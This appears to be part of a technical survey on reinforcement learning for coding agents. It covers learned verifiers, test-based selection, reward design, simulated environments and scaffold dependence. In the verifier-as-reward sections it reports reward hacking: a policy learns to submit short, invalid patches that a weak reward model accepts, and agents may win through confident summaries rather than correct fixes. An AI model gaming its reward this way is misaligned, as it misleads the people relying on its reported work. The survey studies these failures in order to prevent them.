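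The reported gains for each method come from its developers' own experiments. Li and colleagues trained with three random seeds, and their main results had standard deviations below one point, but this is not an independent reproduction. They planned to release their code and branch data but did not publish them with the paper. Cui and colleagues have published their code.

Both teams built their own version of SWE-TRACE, so its results come closer to a cross-check. It beat GRPO on SWE-bench Verified by 2.3 points in one project and 2.7 in the other, which supports the idea that feedback beyond the final test result can help. Neither team tested the other's method, and their starting models and tasks differed, so the scores don't establish whether milestones or replays work better.

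## Learned verifiers that choose among several attempts

During training, hidden tests show which attempts succeeded, but those tests don't exist yet when a developer gives an agent a new bug. The agent can still attempt the repair many times, but the developer wants one patch, so the system needs another way to choose among the attempts. SWE-RL used model-written tests, while other projects used learned verifiers, which are models trained to estimate whether an attempt is correct.

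Pass@k is the highest score any selector can reach, because a selector can't pick a correct patch from a set that has none. Picking at random gives the Pass@1 score on average, so a useful selector scores between the two. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts at each of 100 bugs and produces at least one correct patch for 40 of them, and the selector picks a correct patch for 30. Pass@8 is 40% and Best@8 is 30%. The 10-point gap comes from the ten bugs for which the agent produced a correct patch but the selector chose a wrong one.

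### A verifier that answers yes or no

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder as a verifier for their SWE-Gym agent. It takes the problem statement, the trajectory and the patch as input, and outputs "yes" or "no" to predict whether the attempt solved the problem. They trained it on 1,318 successful and 1,318 failed trajectories, labelled by the SWE-Gym tests. Of the successful ones, 443 came from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 875 from the fine-tuned agent.

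A bare yes or no can't rank two attempts that both get a yes. The selector therefore uses the probabilities that the verifier assigns to the two answers:

```
score = exp(l_yes) / (exp(l_yes) + exp(l_no))
```

Here l_yes and l_no are the log probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, and exp turns them back into probabilities. If "yes" has a probability of 0.54 and "no" has 0.36, the score is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60. The selector submits the attempt with the highest score.

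Using a learned verifier to choose among 16 attempts per task raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.6% to 32.0%. At least one of the 16 attempts was correct on 42.8% of tasks (Pass@16), so on about 54 of the 500 tasks the verifier chose a wrong patch when a correct one was available. Most of the gain came from the first eight attempts, which gave a score of 29.8%, and the next eight added 2.2 points.

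In a comparison with eight attempts per task, a verifier trained only on trajectories from the stronger models levelled off at around 22%. Training only on the agent's own trajectories worked somewhat better, and mixing the two worked best, at about 27%. This is probably because the verifier has to judge this particular agent, whose typical mistakes are rare in the work of GPT-4o or Claude. LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, raised the result to 29.8%. Pan and colleagues suspect that it kept the verifier from fitting its few examples too closely.

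A larger verifier can also make better use of additional attempts. For the agent whose scaffold prescribes more of the workflow, the score stopped improving after four attempts per task with a 7-billion-parameter verifier. With a 32-billion-parameter verifier, it was still improving at eight attempts, having risen from 19.7% to 26.3% on SWE-bench Lite.

### Why written tests and trajectory readers both make mistakes

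For R2E-Gym, Jain and colleagues built two selectors. The first uses a testing agent, a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder. The agent explores the repository, studies the existing tests, and writes a script with ten new ones. The selector then applies a regression filter, which runs the project's existing tests on every candidate patch and keeps only the patches with the best result. Finally, it counts how many of the ten new tests each remaining patch passes. The second selector is a trajectory verifier like SWE-Gym's, based on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder.

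The testing agent's main weakness is that its tests often produce ties. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results on the best-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many tests did not reproduce the bug, so they passed even on the original code. Many others contained errors and failed even on the gold patch. A few, which Jain and colleagues call toxic tests, passed a wrong patch and failed a correct one. For a small share of problems, toxic tests made up as much as 10% of the total.

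The trajectory verifier gives nearly every attempt a different score, but the score may depend on how the agent describes its work. When the researchers trained a verifier on the patches alone, Best@26 fell from 42.8% to 37.6%, even though the patch alone determines whether the repair is correct. The trajectory verifier also accepted one failed attempt at a SymPy task, and its attention was highest on the agent's claims to have reproduced the issue, handled the edge cases and found a working fix.

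The drop to 37.6% shows that the verifier uses the rest of the trajectory and selects worse without it. This isn't necessarily a fault, because a trajectory also contains real evidence, such as the output of tests the agent ran. The SymPy example points more directly to misplaced trust, but it is a single case, and high attention to a passage doesn't prove that the passage decided the answer.

### The hybrid rule

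The two selectors have different weaknesses, so Jain and colleagues combined them:

```
hybrid score = test score + verifier score    if the verifier score is among the n highest
hybrid score = -infinity                      otherwise
```

The test score is the number of generated tests that the patch passes, or 0 if the regression filter rejects it. In practice, the filter compares only the patches that survive the cut to n. Each passed test adds a full point and the verifier's score is at most 1, so the verifier mainly breaks ties among those patches.

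Take three candidate patches for the bookkeeping bug: the correct repair, the earlier special case for "-0", which gets " -0.50" wrong, and a sign check without stripping the spaces, which breaks the existing test for " -3.50". Suppose that none of the ten generated tests can tell these patches apart, and that three of the ten contain mistakes and fail on all of them. With invented verifier scores and n set to 2, the result is:

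| Patch | Existing tests passed | Generated tests passed | Verifier score | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct repair | 3 of 3 | 7 | 0.74 | 7.74 |
| Special case for "-0" | 3 of 3 | 7 | 0.58 | Removed by the cut |
| Sign check without stripping | 2 of 3 | 7, counted as 0 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The hybrid rule picks the correct repair. The verifier alone would choose the patch that breaks an existing test, and the tests alone would leave the correct repair tied with the special case.

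The cut protects against toxic tests. Without the cut, if one of the three faulty tests checked for the special case's wrong answer, that patch would pass eight tests and win with 8.58 points. But the cut also discards a correct patch if the verifier ranks it too low, no matter how many tests it passes.

On SWE-bench Verified, the testing agent alone levelled off at 43.7% and the trajectory verifier alone at 42.8%. The hybrid reached 49.4% with 16 attempts and 51.0% with 26. It reached 49.8% when it did not keep only the attempts with the n highest verifier scores.

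More than half of the hybrid's advantage over the verifier came from tests that the projects already had. Filtering with these regression tests alone raised the verifier's result from 42.9% to 47.4%, and the generated tests accounted for the rest. Extra runs of the testing agent also helped more than extra repair attempts. Increasing the repair attempts from 16 to 21 raised the score from 47.6% to 48.4%, while instead adding five runs of the testing agent, which are usually cheaper, raised it to 49.3%.

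### How much of the gap selectors close

Together AI used the same hybrid approach for DeepSWE, with a trajectory verifier trained on correct and incorrect patches. It did not use the verifier in DeepSWE's reinforcement learning. The last column of the table gives the selector's gain over a single attempt as a share of the largest possible gain.

| Agent | One attempt | Attempts per task | Selector's choice | Pass@k | Share of possible gain |
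|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym (Pan and colleagues) | 20.6% | 16 | 32.0% | 42.8% | 51% |
| R2E-Gym (Jain and colleagues) | 34.4% | 26 | 51.0% | 64.4% | 55% |
| DeepSWE (Together AI) | 42.2% | 16 | 59.0% | 71.0% | 58% |

Selection added 16.8 points to DeepSWE's score, almost as much as the 19 points from six days of reinforcement learning. But training is done once, while selection multiplies the compute for every repair by the number of attempts and adds the compute to run the selector. Half as many attempts gave nearly the same result, 57.9%. Extending the agent's context beyond 32,000 tokens added at most 2 points.

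A verifier that works for one agent may fail for another. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba's Qwen team applied several verifiers to 32 attempts per task by newer agents. One of these agents, Qwen3-Coder-Max, solved 67.0% of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt. Using SWE-Gym's verifier to choose among its 32 attempts lowered the score to 65.4%, no better than choosing at random. DeepSWE's trajectory verifier, used without tests, reached 66.2%.

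Limited context length may explain part of this failure. SWE-Gym's verifier was trained on trajectories of up to 32,000 tokens, and when Shum and colleagues limited their own verifier to that length, it could score only 12.5% of the trajectories. Their final verifier, SWE-RM, accepts up to 256,000 tokens and was trained on about 100,000 trajectories. It raised Qwen3-Coder-Max to 74.6% and the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0%.

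The amount of training data had a large effect. Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories could make worse choices as the number of attempts grew, because each added attempt is another chance for a wrong patch to score too high and be chosen.

### From choosing attempts to rewarding them

A learned verifier could also supply the reward during training. It would give different scores to attempts that all fail the tests, so GRPO could still learn from a group of eight failures. It might also recognize a correct repair that a badly written test rejects.

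A verifier that chooses well among attempts can still work poorly as the reward in reinforcement learning. Shum and colleagues compared two early verifiers, A and B, that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. As rewards, A produced steady improvement, while B made training unstable until the training collapsed.

Selection uses only the highest score, while reinforcement learning uses all of them. Suppose a verifier gives two correct attempts scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and two wrong attempts 0.8 and 0.2. The selector picks the correct attempt scored 0.9. When the same scores are used as rewards in training, their average is 0.55, so the update discourages the correct attempt scored 0.3, which has an advantage of -0.25, and encourages the wrong attempt scored 0.8, which has an advantage of +0.25.

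To detect such errors, Shum and colleagues measured two further properties:

- AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. In the example, this holds for three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.
- Calibration is the match between scores and success rates. Of all attempts that score about 0.7, about 70% should be correct. The calibration error sorts the attempts into ten score bands and averages the mismatch, giving more weight to bands with more attempts.

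Verifier A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third as large. These differences may well explain the collapse, but the comparison doesn't isolate them. Both verifiers had 20,000 training examples, but A's came from several models and task collections, with two successes for every failure. B's came from one task collection and a model that wasn't among those tested, with four failures for every success.

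Neither AUC nor calibration measures exactly how useful a verifier is for group-based training. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, but the researchers calculated AUC over attempts at all 500 tasks together. A verifier could therefore get a good AUC partly by recognizing easy tasks, which would not help it rank eight attempts at the same task. If a verifier overrates every attempt at a task by 0.2, its calibration is poor, but the error disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average.

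### Combining the verifier with tests

The main experiment trained a version of Qwen3-30B-A3B, after some supervised fine-tuning, with a reward that combined test results and SWE-RM's score *s*:

```
reward = 1 + s       if the attempt resolves the issue
reward = s           if the agent submits a patch that does not
reward = -0.5 + s    if the attempt is unfinished
```

Because *s* lies between 0 and 1, a submitted patch that fails can never receive a higher reward than one that passes. The verifier affects only the ranking among passing patches and among failing ones.

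With this reward, the model reached 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% when the reward was based only on Fail-to-Pass tests. Using only the verifier's score gave faster progress at first but a weaker final result. The table shows the models' results on other benchmarks, including Terminal Bench, which tests command-line work.

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
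|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Poorly calibrated verifier only | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

The three-point gain on SWE-bench Verified equals 15 tasks and could be partly chance, but the combined reward also led on the other four benchmarks. The combined reward penalizes unfinished attempts, while the test-only reward used only test results, so some of the gain may come from the penalty rather than the verifier.

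On the benchmarks in the table, SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests, so a good verifier can come close to replacing test runs during reinforcement learning. Building SWE-RM still required Fail-to-Pass tests to label its 100,000 training trajectories, so it may have learned to accept a patch that fixes the reported bug but breaks something else.

The formula also leaves the policy some room to exploit the verifier. If all eight attempts at a task fail, the update favours the failures that the verifier scores highest, which may be near misses or attempts with confident summaries. The survey by Masud and colleagues describes a stricter design, Posterior-GRPO, which adds a learned score for the quality of the reasoning only when the code passes its tests. Failed attempts then get no extra reward, but groups in which every attempt fails give no training signal.

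### Training without running any code

*SWE-World* replaces the whole executable environment. Ordinary software handles searching, reading and editing files. When the agent runs a program, a language model predicts the output. When the agent submits a patch, a reward model writes a simulated test report and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

Unlike the verifiers for SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym, this reward model is given the hidden tests and the gold patch, which is reasonable because both are available in training. After supervised fine-tuning on simulated trajectories, reinforcement learning raised the SWE-bench Verified score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder from 52.0% to 55.0%, and that of a 4-billion-parameter model from 25.6% to 30.0%. These gains are over the fine-tuned models, not over reinforcement learning with real tests, so they don't show how much the simulation reduces accuracy.

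The same reward model raised the larger agent to 68.2% by choosing among eight attempts. R2E-Gym's trajectory verifier reached 59.4% in the same comparison, which is unfair because only *SWE-World*'s model had the hidden tests and the gold patch. Neither exists for a new bug, so the 68.2% doesn't predict how well the reward model would work in practice.

The team trained one version of the reward model to reason before predicting the test results and another to predict them directly. With 4,000 training examples each, the reasoning version reached 71.2% accuracy and the direct version 57.8%. When the team used a reward model without reasoning in reinforcement learning, the agent's attempts became drastically shorter after step 20 because the policy had learned to submit short, invalid patches that the reward model accepted. This did not happen in the run with the reasoning version. In a separate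 test, however, about 22% of the patches accepted by the 32-billion-parameter version failed the real tests.

This kind of failure is specific to training. A selector judges attempts by an agent that was not trained against it, so its errors stay about as common as they were in testing. Reinforcement learning rewards patches that the reward model wrongly scores highly, so those patches become more common. *The Verification Horizon* compares how well different types of reward resist this problem. Tests are easy to run and fairly hard to exploit but cover only a small part of what users want. Language-model judges can cover more, but a stronger policy finds their weaknesses more easily.

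Some teams therefore avoid learned rewards. Cui and colleagues designed their milestone credit to work without a reward model or a language model as judge, and *CodeMidas* (2026) applies GRPO with only generated tests. Masud and colleagues would use learned scores, like text similarity, only to support test results. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) proposes a learned model as a lighter alternative to reinforcement learning. The model scores individual actions to guide the agent while it works.

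### Improving the verifier along with the agent

*The Verification Horizon* recommends continuing to train the verifier as the policy improves, since a fixed verifier may become easier to exploit. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses no separate verifier. The policy compares its own attempts at a task, and the training program uses these preferences to refine the test-based reward. The judge therefore changes whenever the policy does, but a policy that misunderstands an issue can misjudge the repair for the same reason.

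*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve a verifier that writes assertions, which are statements that must be true if the code is correct. The training program tests these assertions on repairs known to be correct and on incorrect variants, and rewards those that expose the incorrect variants.

On 270 issues kept out of training, this raised the verifier's precision, the share of accepted repairs that are correct, from 26.8% to 41.7%, so more than half of the accepted repairs were still wrong. Pass@1 rose from 35.2% after supervised training to 43.0%, and Pass@8 from 51.1% to 60.7%. The higher Pass@8 means the agent produced correct patches for more issues, which better selection alone can't achieve. Precision also improved on three unfamiliar collections of tasks, but the share of resolved issues improved on only two of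 them.

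## How the choice of scaffold changes what is learned

The scaffold determines which actions the model can take, what text it sees before each action, whether it plans the next step itself, and when the attempt ends. Training then reinforces whatever earned a reward from the tests or verifiers under those conditions, and some of what the model learns may be of little use with a different scaffold.

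### Fixed workflows and free tool loops

In a fixed workflow, a program chooses the steps and the model supplies an answer at each one. Agentless Mini, SWE-RL's scaffold, would first prompt the model to name the file that contains the bookkeeping bug, then send it that file's full text and request an edit. It would separately prompt the model to write tests that reproduce the bug and to choose existing tests to run. The program would then run the tests and submit the highest-ranked patch. An edit that breaks the test for " -3.50" may drop in the ranking, but the program never sends the failure back to the model, so the model can't correct the edit.

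In a free tool loop, such as OpenHands, SWE-agent or R2E-Gym's scaffold, the model chooses each action after reading the result of the last one. It can run the existing tests, detect the leading space and fix its patch. It can also keep opening irrelevant files or repeating the same command until it runs out of steps.

| | Fixed workflow (Agentless Mini) | Free tool loop (R2E-Gym's four tools) |
|---|---|---|
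| Available actions | Written answers to set requests | Shell commands, code search, viewing and editing files, finishing |
| What the model sees before an edit | The issue and the full text of the chosen files | The issue and the output of its earlier actions |
| Who plans | The program | The model |
| When the attempt ends | After the program's last step | When the model calls the finish tool or reaches a limit |

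MoatlessTools, the second scaffold in the SWE-Gym experiments, also confines the model to a predefined workflow. According to Pan and colleagues, such workflows reduce the need for long-term planning, but people have to design them, they may not suit new kinds of issue, and a problem at one stage can make the whole attempt fail.

### The same model in different scaffolds

The scaffold makes a large difference even before training. The untrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Coder solved 19.0% of SWE-bench Lite in MoatlessTools and 3.0% in OpenHands. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 7.0% and 1.0%.

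The larger model left the code unchanged in 24.3% of attempts in MoatlessTools and 27.0% in OpenHands. Among the attempts that did change the code, about 25% were correct in MoatlessTools and 4% in OpenHands. The MoatlessTools workflow therefore also made the model's patches more likely to be correct.

This difference would also affect reinforcement learning. If every task were equally hard, all eight attempts in a group would fail on 78% of tasks at a 3% success rate, but on only 19% of tasks at a 19% success rate.

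Stronger models depend less on the scaffold. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified in mini-swe-agent, which offers only a shell, and at 63.2% in SWE-agent with additional tools. These comparisons are not fully controlled. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) points out that benchmark scores also reflect prompts, step limits and spending caps.

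### SWE-Gym's self-improvement runs

When Pan and colleagues added the 32-billion-parameter model's own successful attempts to its training data in OpenHands, its score on SWE-bench Lite fell from 15.3% to 8.7%. The model had made six attempts at each SWE-Gym task, and about 6% of them passed.

In MoatlessTools, the model made 30 attempts at each of 230 easier tasks. The team kept at most two successful attempts per task, preferring those with the fewest model responses, and fine-tuned the model on them. They then repeated the process with the improved model. The last column of the table is the share of tasks solved divided by the share of attempts that changed any code.

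| Model | Rounds of training | Code left unchanged | Tasks solved | Success when the code changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0 | 56.3% | 7.0% | 16% |
| | 1 | 29.0% | 9.0% | 13% |
| | 2 | 23.3% | 10.0% | 13% |
| 32 billion parameters | 0 | 24.3% | 19.0% | 25% |
| | 1 | 18.3% | 19.7% | 24% |
| | 2 | 9.7% | 19.7% | 22% |

Both models learned to produce patches more often, but the patches were no more likely to be correct. In its second round, the larger model nearly halved the number of attempts without a patch but solved no additional tasks. Overall, it solved two more tasks out of 300.

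Pan and colleagues suspected that the simple training method limited the results in both scaffolds. For the larger model's small gain in MoatlessTools, they also blamed the restricted actions. Both runs trained only on successful attempts and neither was online reinforcement learning, although the MoatlessTools run did collect new attempts from the updated model.

The runs don't isolate the effect of the scaffold, because they also differed in their tasks, number of attempts and mixture of examples. Repeated successes on easy tasks may have contributed to the drop with OpenHands, since the team describes capping them only for MoatlessTools.

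### What SWE-RL's workflow left out of training

Wei and colleagues trained their model only to edit files already in its prompt, so it had no practice in searching a repository, running code, or recovering from a failed command or broken test.

Even the choice of files in the prompt affected what the model learned. In early experiments, the prompt contained only the files the developer had changed, so the model learned to edit every file it received. The team then used another model to identify related files that needed no change and added them to the prompts.

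At test time, the SWE-RL model also chose the files, wrote reproduction tests and selected existing tests to run, although it had not trained on any of these steps. Wei and colleagues describe this as generalization. The result shows that the model could still do these steps after training on edits, but not that the training made it better at them, since a general model like Llama 3.3 can attempt them from a prompt alone.

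Agentless Mini handled bad patches by choosing one of 500 candidates for each issue, so SWE-RL's 41.0% score doesn't measure how well the model would have corrected a patch after seeing a test fail.

### Step limits and the submit action

In a free tool loop, a correct repair may receive no reward if the agent never submits it. Projects treat unfinished attempts differently, from masking in DeepSWE to half a reward in SWE-Master, but under all of these rules the agent also learns when to stop. If an agent needs 30 steps to find and check a repair, a limit of 25 steps favours attempts that skip the checks, even if more of their patches are wrong.

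Filtering supervised training data can teach similar habits. The Qwen Team removed teacher trajectories that failed the task, lacked a completion signal, or contained malformed tool calls (*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, 2026). In the MoatlessTools run, preferring short successes also gave the model more examples of quick repairs than of slow, careful ones.

An agent may then do badly with a different step limit. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested SWE-smith's 32-billion-parameter model on writing individual methods in the Django repository. Using the SWE-agent scaffold, the model scored 39.62 with a limit of ten steps and 63.51 with 75, the limit in SWE-smith's own evaluation. It scored 66.57 without any scaffold, so the scaffold did not help on this simpler task even with the longer limit. The 7-billion-parameter version, however,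 scored 24.51 with ten steps and only 5.85 without the scaffold.

### Moving a trained model to another scaffold

*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) measured what happens when a fine-tuned model is moved to a different scaffold. Their software intercepts a scaffold's requests to its usual model and sends them to another, so they could run open models inside Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent, without altering the agent. They also used OpenCode, an open-source terminal agent, and mini-swe-agent, an agent of about 100 lines of code.

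The table gives scores on SWE-bench Verified. The numbers in brackets are the gains over the untrained model in the same scaffold.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6% (+23.6) | 44.2% (+21.0) | 8.4% (-10.0) | 37.6% (+29.6) |
| SERA | 54.2% (+25.2) | 33.4% (+10.2) | 35.8% (+17.4) | 26.4% (+18.4) |
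| Nex-N1 | 50.5% (+21.5) | 50.8% (+27.6) | 26.2% (+7.8) | 15.6% (+7.6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, untrained | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius SWE-rebench | 49.7% (+24.5) | 46.0% (+19.2) | 35.8% (+8.2) | 20.4% (+6.4) |

SWE-Lego and the Nebius model were trained on OpenHands trajectories, Nex-N1 on trajectories in several formats, and SERA on trajectories from another pipeline. The fine-tuned models' scores vary by more points across scaffolds than those of models without this fine-tuning, so Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning ties a model to the conventions of its training scaffold.

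Outside OpenHands, the fine-tuned models still beat their untrained versions in 11 of 12 cases, which suggests that much of what they learned carried over. However, in half of these cases the gain was less than half as large as in OpenHands. The untrained models also depended on the scaffold. Qwen3-32B lost almost three quarters of its score when moved from OpenHands to mini-swe-agent, while the fine-tuned SWE-Lego lost less than a third.

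The OpenHands column is also less reliable than the others. The models' developers reported all of its scores except the one for the untrained Qwen3-32B, and they may have used different settings.

Training can transfer between two scaffolds better in one direction than in the other. The Qwen Team studied this during mid-training, a stage between general pretraining and fine-tuning. More training on trajectories from one scaffold kept improving results in that scaffold but transferred weakly to others. Models trained on OpenHands trajectories did poorly in SWE-agent, while those trained on SWE-agent trajectories transferred moderately well to OpenHands. The team suggests that OpenHands is more specialized for software repair.

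These results come from training on recorded trajectories. For reinforcement learning, *LEGO-RL* (2026) similarly warns that a gain under one agent's control flow may not hold under another's.

### Failures of format and failures of strategy

A trained model can fail in a new scaffold because the scaffold can't parse its commands. For example, a model that learned to repair `parse_amount` by calling an editing tool may identify the right change but leave the file untouched if the new scaffold accepts only shell commands. This is a failure of format. In a failure of strategy, the scaffold executes every command, but the model edits the wrong file, skips the tests or stops too early.

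SWE-Lego scored 8.4% in OpenCode mainly because OpenCode's parser couldn't read the model's tool calls, and most attempts contained no usable action. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the model could repair code there. SERA's and Nex-N1's requests initially failed in Claude Code because their context length conflicted with a fixed limit. Thangarajah and colleagues extended the models' context before measuring the scores in the table.

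The team believes that much of the remaining gap is strategic and comes from planning habits. Scaffolds differ in whether they prompt the model to plan before it edits anything, how they divide the work, and how they respond to failures. To test whether plans matter, the team ran Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B in Claude Code with plans from different sources. It solved 42.8% of SWE-bench Verified without a plan, 48.2% with its own plan, and 57.8% with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

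This shows that a good plan helps, but not that planning habits explain the gap between scaffolds. The planner could explore the repository for up to 500 turns before writing a plan, so a plan from Sonnet may already have named the faulty file and described the repair. The improvement could come from a stronger model doing the hardest part of the task.

In the training experiment, GLM-4.7 worked inside Claude Code, first writing a plan and then carrying it out. The team then fine-tuned the Qwen model on its successful trajectories from 576 tasks. The table compares the Qwen model before and after this distillation.

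| Scaffold | Without a plan, before → after | With its own plan, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, used in training | 42.8% → 52.8% | 48.2% → 55.8% |
| OpenCode | 46.0% → 47.6% | 47.4% → 49.4% |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4% → 39.2% | 37.2% → 42.4% |

The model improved in all three scaffolds, but the gains were largest in the one it had trained in. In OpenCode, it solved only eight to ten more tasks out of 500. The model also kept its improvement in a newer version of Claude Code, where it solved 54.6% of tasks without a plan.

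Some of what the model learned was therefore more general than the details of one program. This may not have been planning, since successful trajectories also contain examples of searching, editing and testing. Thangarajah and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate planning from this general practice, or from differences in tool formats and context handling.

### Kimi-Dev's path from a workflow to free tool use

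*Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that training in a fixed workflow can prepare a model for a free tool loop. Each step in a workflow is a short problem with its own checkable answer, so reinforcement learning does not have to assign credit across dozens of actions. The model can learn to find faulty files and write repairs in the workflow, then learn to use tools from fewer examples.

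The team, led by Moonshot AI, started from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model:

1. Mid-training on about 150 billion tokens, mostly based on GitHub changes, taught the model how developers fix bugs and write tests.
2. Supervised training on DeepSeek-R1's answers taught it to reason at length before answering.
3. Reinforcement learning improved its edits. Repairs earned a test-based reward, and a test written by the model earned 1 if it failed on the original code and passed after the developer's fix.
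4. Supervised training on SWE-smith's 5,016 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet adapted it to SWE-agent.

After the third stage, the model solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified in a workflow that generated 40 patches and 40 tests per issue and selected one patch, and 48.0% when the workflow generated only one of each. After the fourth stage, it solved 48.6% in SWE-agent with one attempt per task. SWE-smith's own model, trained on the same trajectories, reached 40.2%, but it had fewer than half as many parameters.

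A fairer comparison uses the same 72-billion-parameter model before the first training stage and after each of the first three. The team adapted each version to SWE-agent with different numbers of trajectories. After reinforcement learning, the model needed 100 trajectories to match the base model's best result, which took all 5,016. This is strong evidence that the earlier training made adaptation easier.

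Reinforcement learning probably accounts for only part of this advantage, because the version trained with just the first two stages, before reinforcement learning, performed about as well with most amounts of adaptation data.

Before any adaptation, reinforcement learning even seems to have hurt the model's performance in SWE-agent. The team suggests that the model had grown too used to the workflow's input and output format. If so, the problem was one of format, and a small number of examples could correct it.

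The team also looked at which skills carried over. SWE-agent's instructions suggest exploring the repository, reproducing the bug, editing the code, testing the repair and checking unusual cases, but the model can repeat or reorder these steps. A language model marked the point in each trajectory where the agent had finished its first repair but not yet tested it. Over three attempts at each of the 500 tasks, the code was already correct at that point in 484 attempts by the adapted base model and 605 by the model trained with reinforcement learning. Later testing and revision added 94 successes for the base model and 113 for the reinforcement learning model. Most of the improvement therefore came from better first repairs, the skill that the workflow had trained most directly.

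However, the model had also trained on tool use before its adaptation. The mid-training data included simulated sessions in which an agent searched, opened and edited files with tools but could not run code. The team repeated this material four times, so it made up roughly 40 of the 150 billion tokens. The experiments support mixed preparation before free tool use, but because no comparison run left this material out, they can't show that workflow training alone would work as well.

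### Training in several scaffolds at once

Training in several scaffolds might keep a model from relying on the details of one, but variety in supervised training is not always enough. Nex-N1, which was trained on trajectories in several formats, did as well in Claude Code as in OpenHands but much worse in OpenCode and mini-swe-agent.

Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, tested the idea with reinforcement learning. They recorded 5,543 attempts at 183 SWE-Gym tasks in four scaffolds: Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. They then trained two versions of a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on these attempts. For one version, they compared attempts only within the same scaffold, and for the other, they compared all attempts at a task.

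Suppose four attempts at the bookkeeping bug pass in OpenHands and four fail in Aider. Every advantage is 0 if each scaffold's attempts form their own group, because the rewards within each group are identical. When the program combines the groups, the passes get an advantage of +1 and the failures get -1. This gives training a signal, but part of it may only reflect that OpenHands was easier to use.

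| Comparison group | Average gain in the four training scaffolds | Gain in an unseen scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Same task and same scaffold | +0.48 points | -0.03 points |
| Same task, all scaffolds | +0.77 points | +0.13 points |

None of these gains is clearly distinguishable from zero. The choice of scaffold mattered far more, with average scores on SWE-bench Verified ranging from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands. The scaffold also had a much larger effect than reinforcement learning on how often the model searched, edited and ran tests.

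This is a weak test of whether the benefits of reinforcement learning transfer, because the training produced little benefit. The model was small, solved few tasks, and learned from a fixed set of old attempts. Collecting new attempts once, halfway through training, made no clear difference.

*OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports larger gains from supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, although on a different agent benchmark, ClawEval. Training Qwen3-30B-A3B in the ZeroClaw scaffold raised its score by 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex, neither of which it had trained in. Training in all three scaffolds raised those scores by 9.5 and 20.3 points, and also gave a better result in ZeroClaw than training there alone. The improvement in ZeroClaw suggests that the variety of scaffolds itself helped. The larger gains in OpenClaw and Codex do not measure transfer to unfamiliar scaffolds,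 because the model had now trained in both.

Other teams vary the scaffold more systematically. For *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi built small scaffolds from interchangeable prompts, tools and methods of managing context. It preferred these to complete commercial agents, which add many of their own safeguards and instructions. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the policy on each task with a few similar scaffold configurations and varies the configurations widely across tasks.

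The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a supervised stage that includes trajectories from the OpenHands, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent scaffolds. Including these trajectories improved generalization in the developers' internal tests. Reinforcement learning then uses the same scaffold that customers use, so the model trains with the tools and limits it will have after release.

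## Training inside an unmodified coding agent

Laguna's developers can train in the scaffold their customers use because it is their own. Other researchers usually have to work with agents that someone else wrote, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, and many train the model in a simplified copy of the agent.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (*Polar*, 2026) ran the small model Qwen3.5-4B in several unmodified agents. It solved about a third of SWE-bench Verified tasks in Qwen Code, the agent made for its model family, but under 4% in Codex. Reinforcement learning inside Codex closed most of that gap.

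Training inside an existing agent is difficult because reinforcement learning needs the exact tokens that the model chose, while the agent handles only text.

### How a transcript loses the model's tokens

An ordinary coding agent sends the whole conversation to a model server before each action. The server converts the text to tokens, the model adds new ones, and the server converts those back to text. Suppose the model starts the bookkeeping task with this tool call:

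```json
{"name":"bash","arguments":{"cmd":"grep -n parse_amount money.py"}}
```

The server turns the call into a structured object so that the agent can run the command. When the agent sends the conversation back for the second turn, the server writes the object out as text again, with its own spacing:

```json
{"name": "bash", "arguments": {"cmd": "grep -n parse_amount money.py"}}
```

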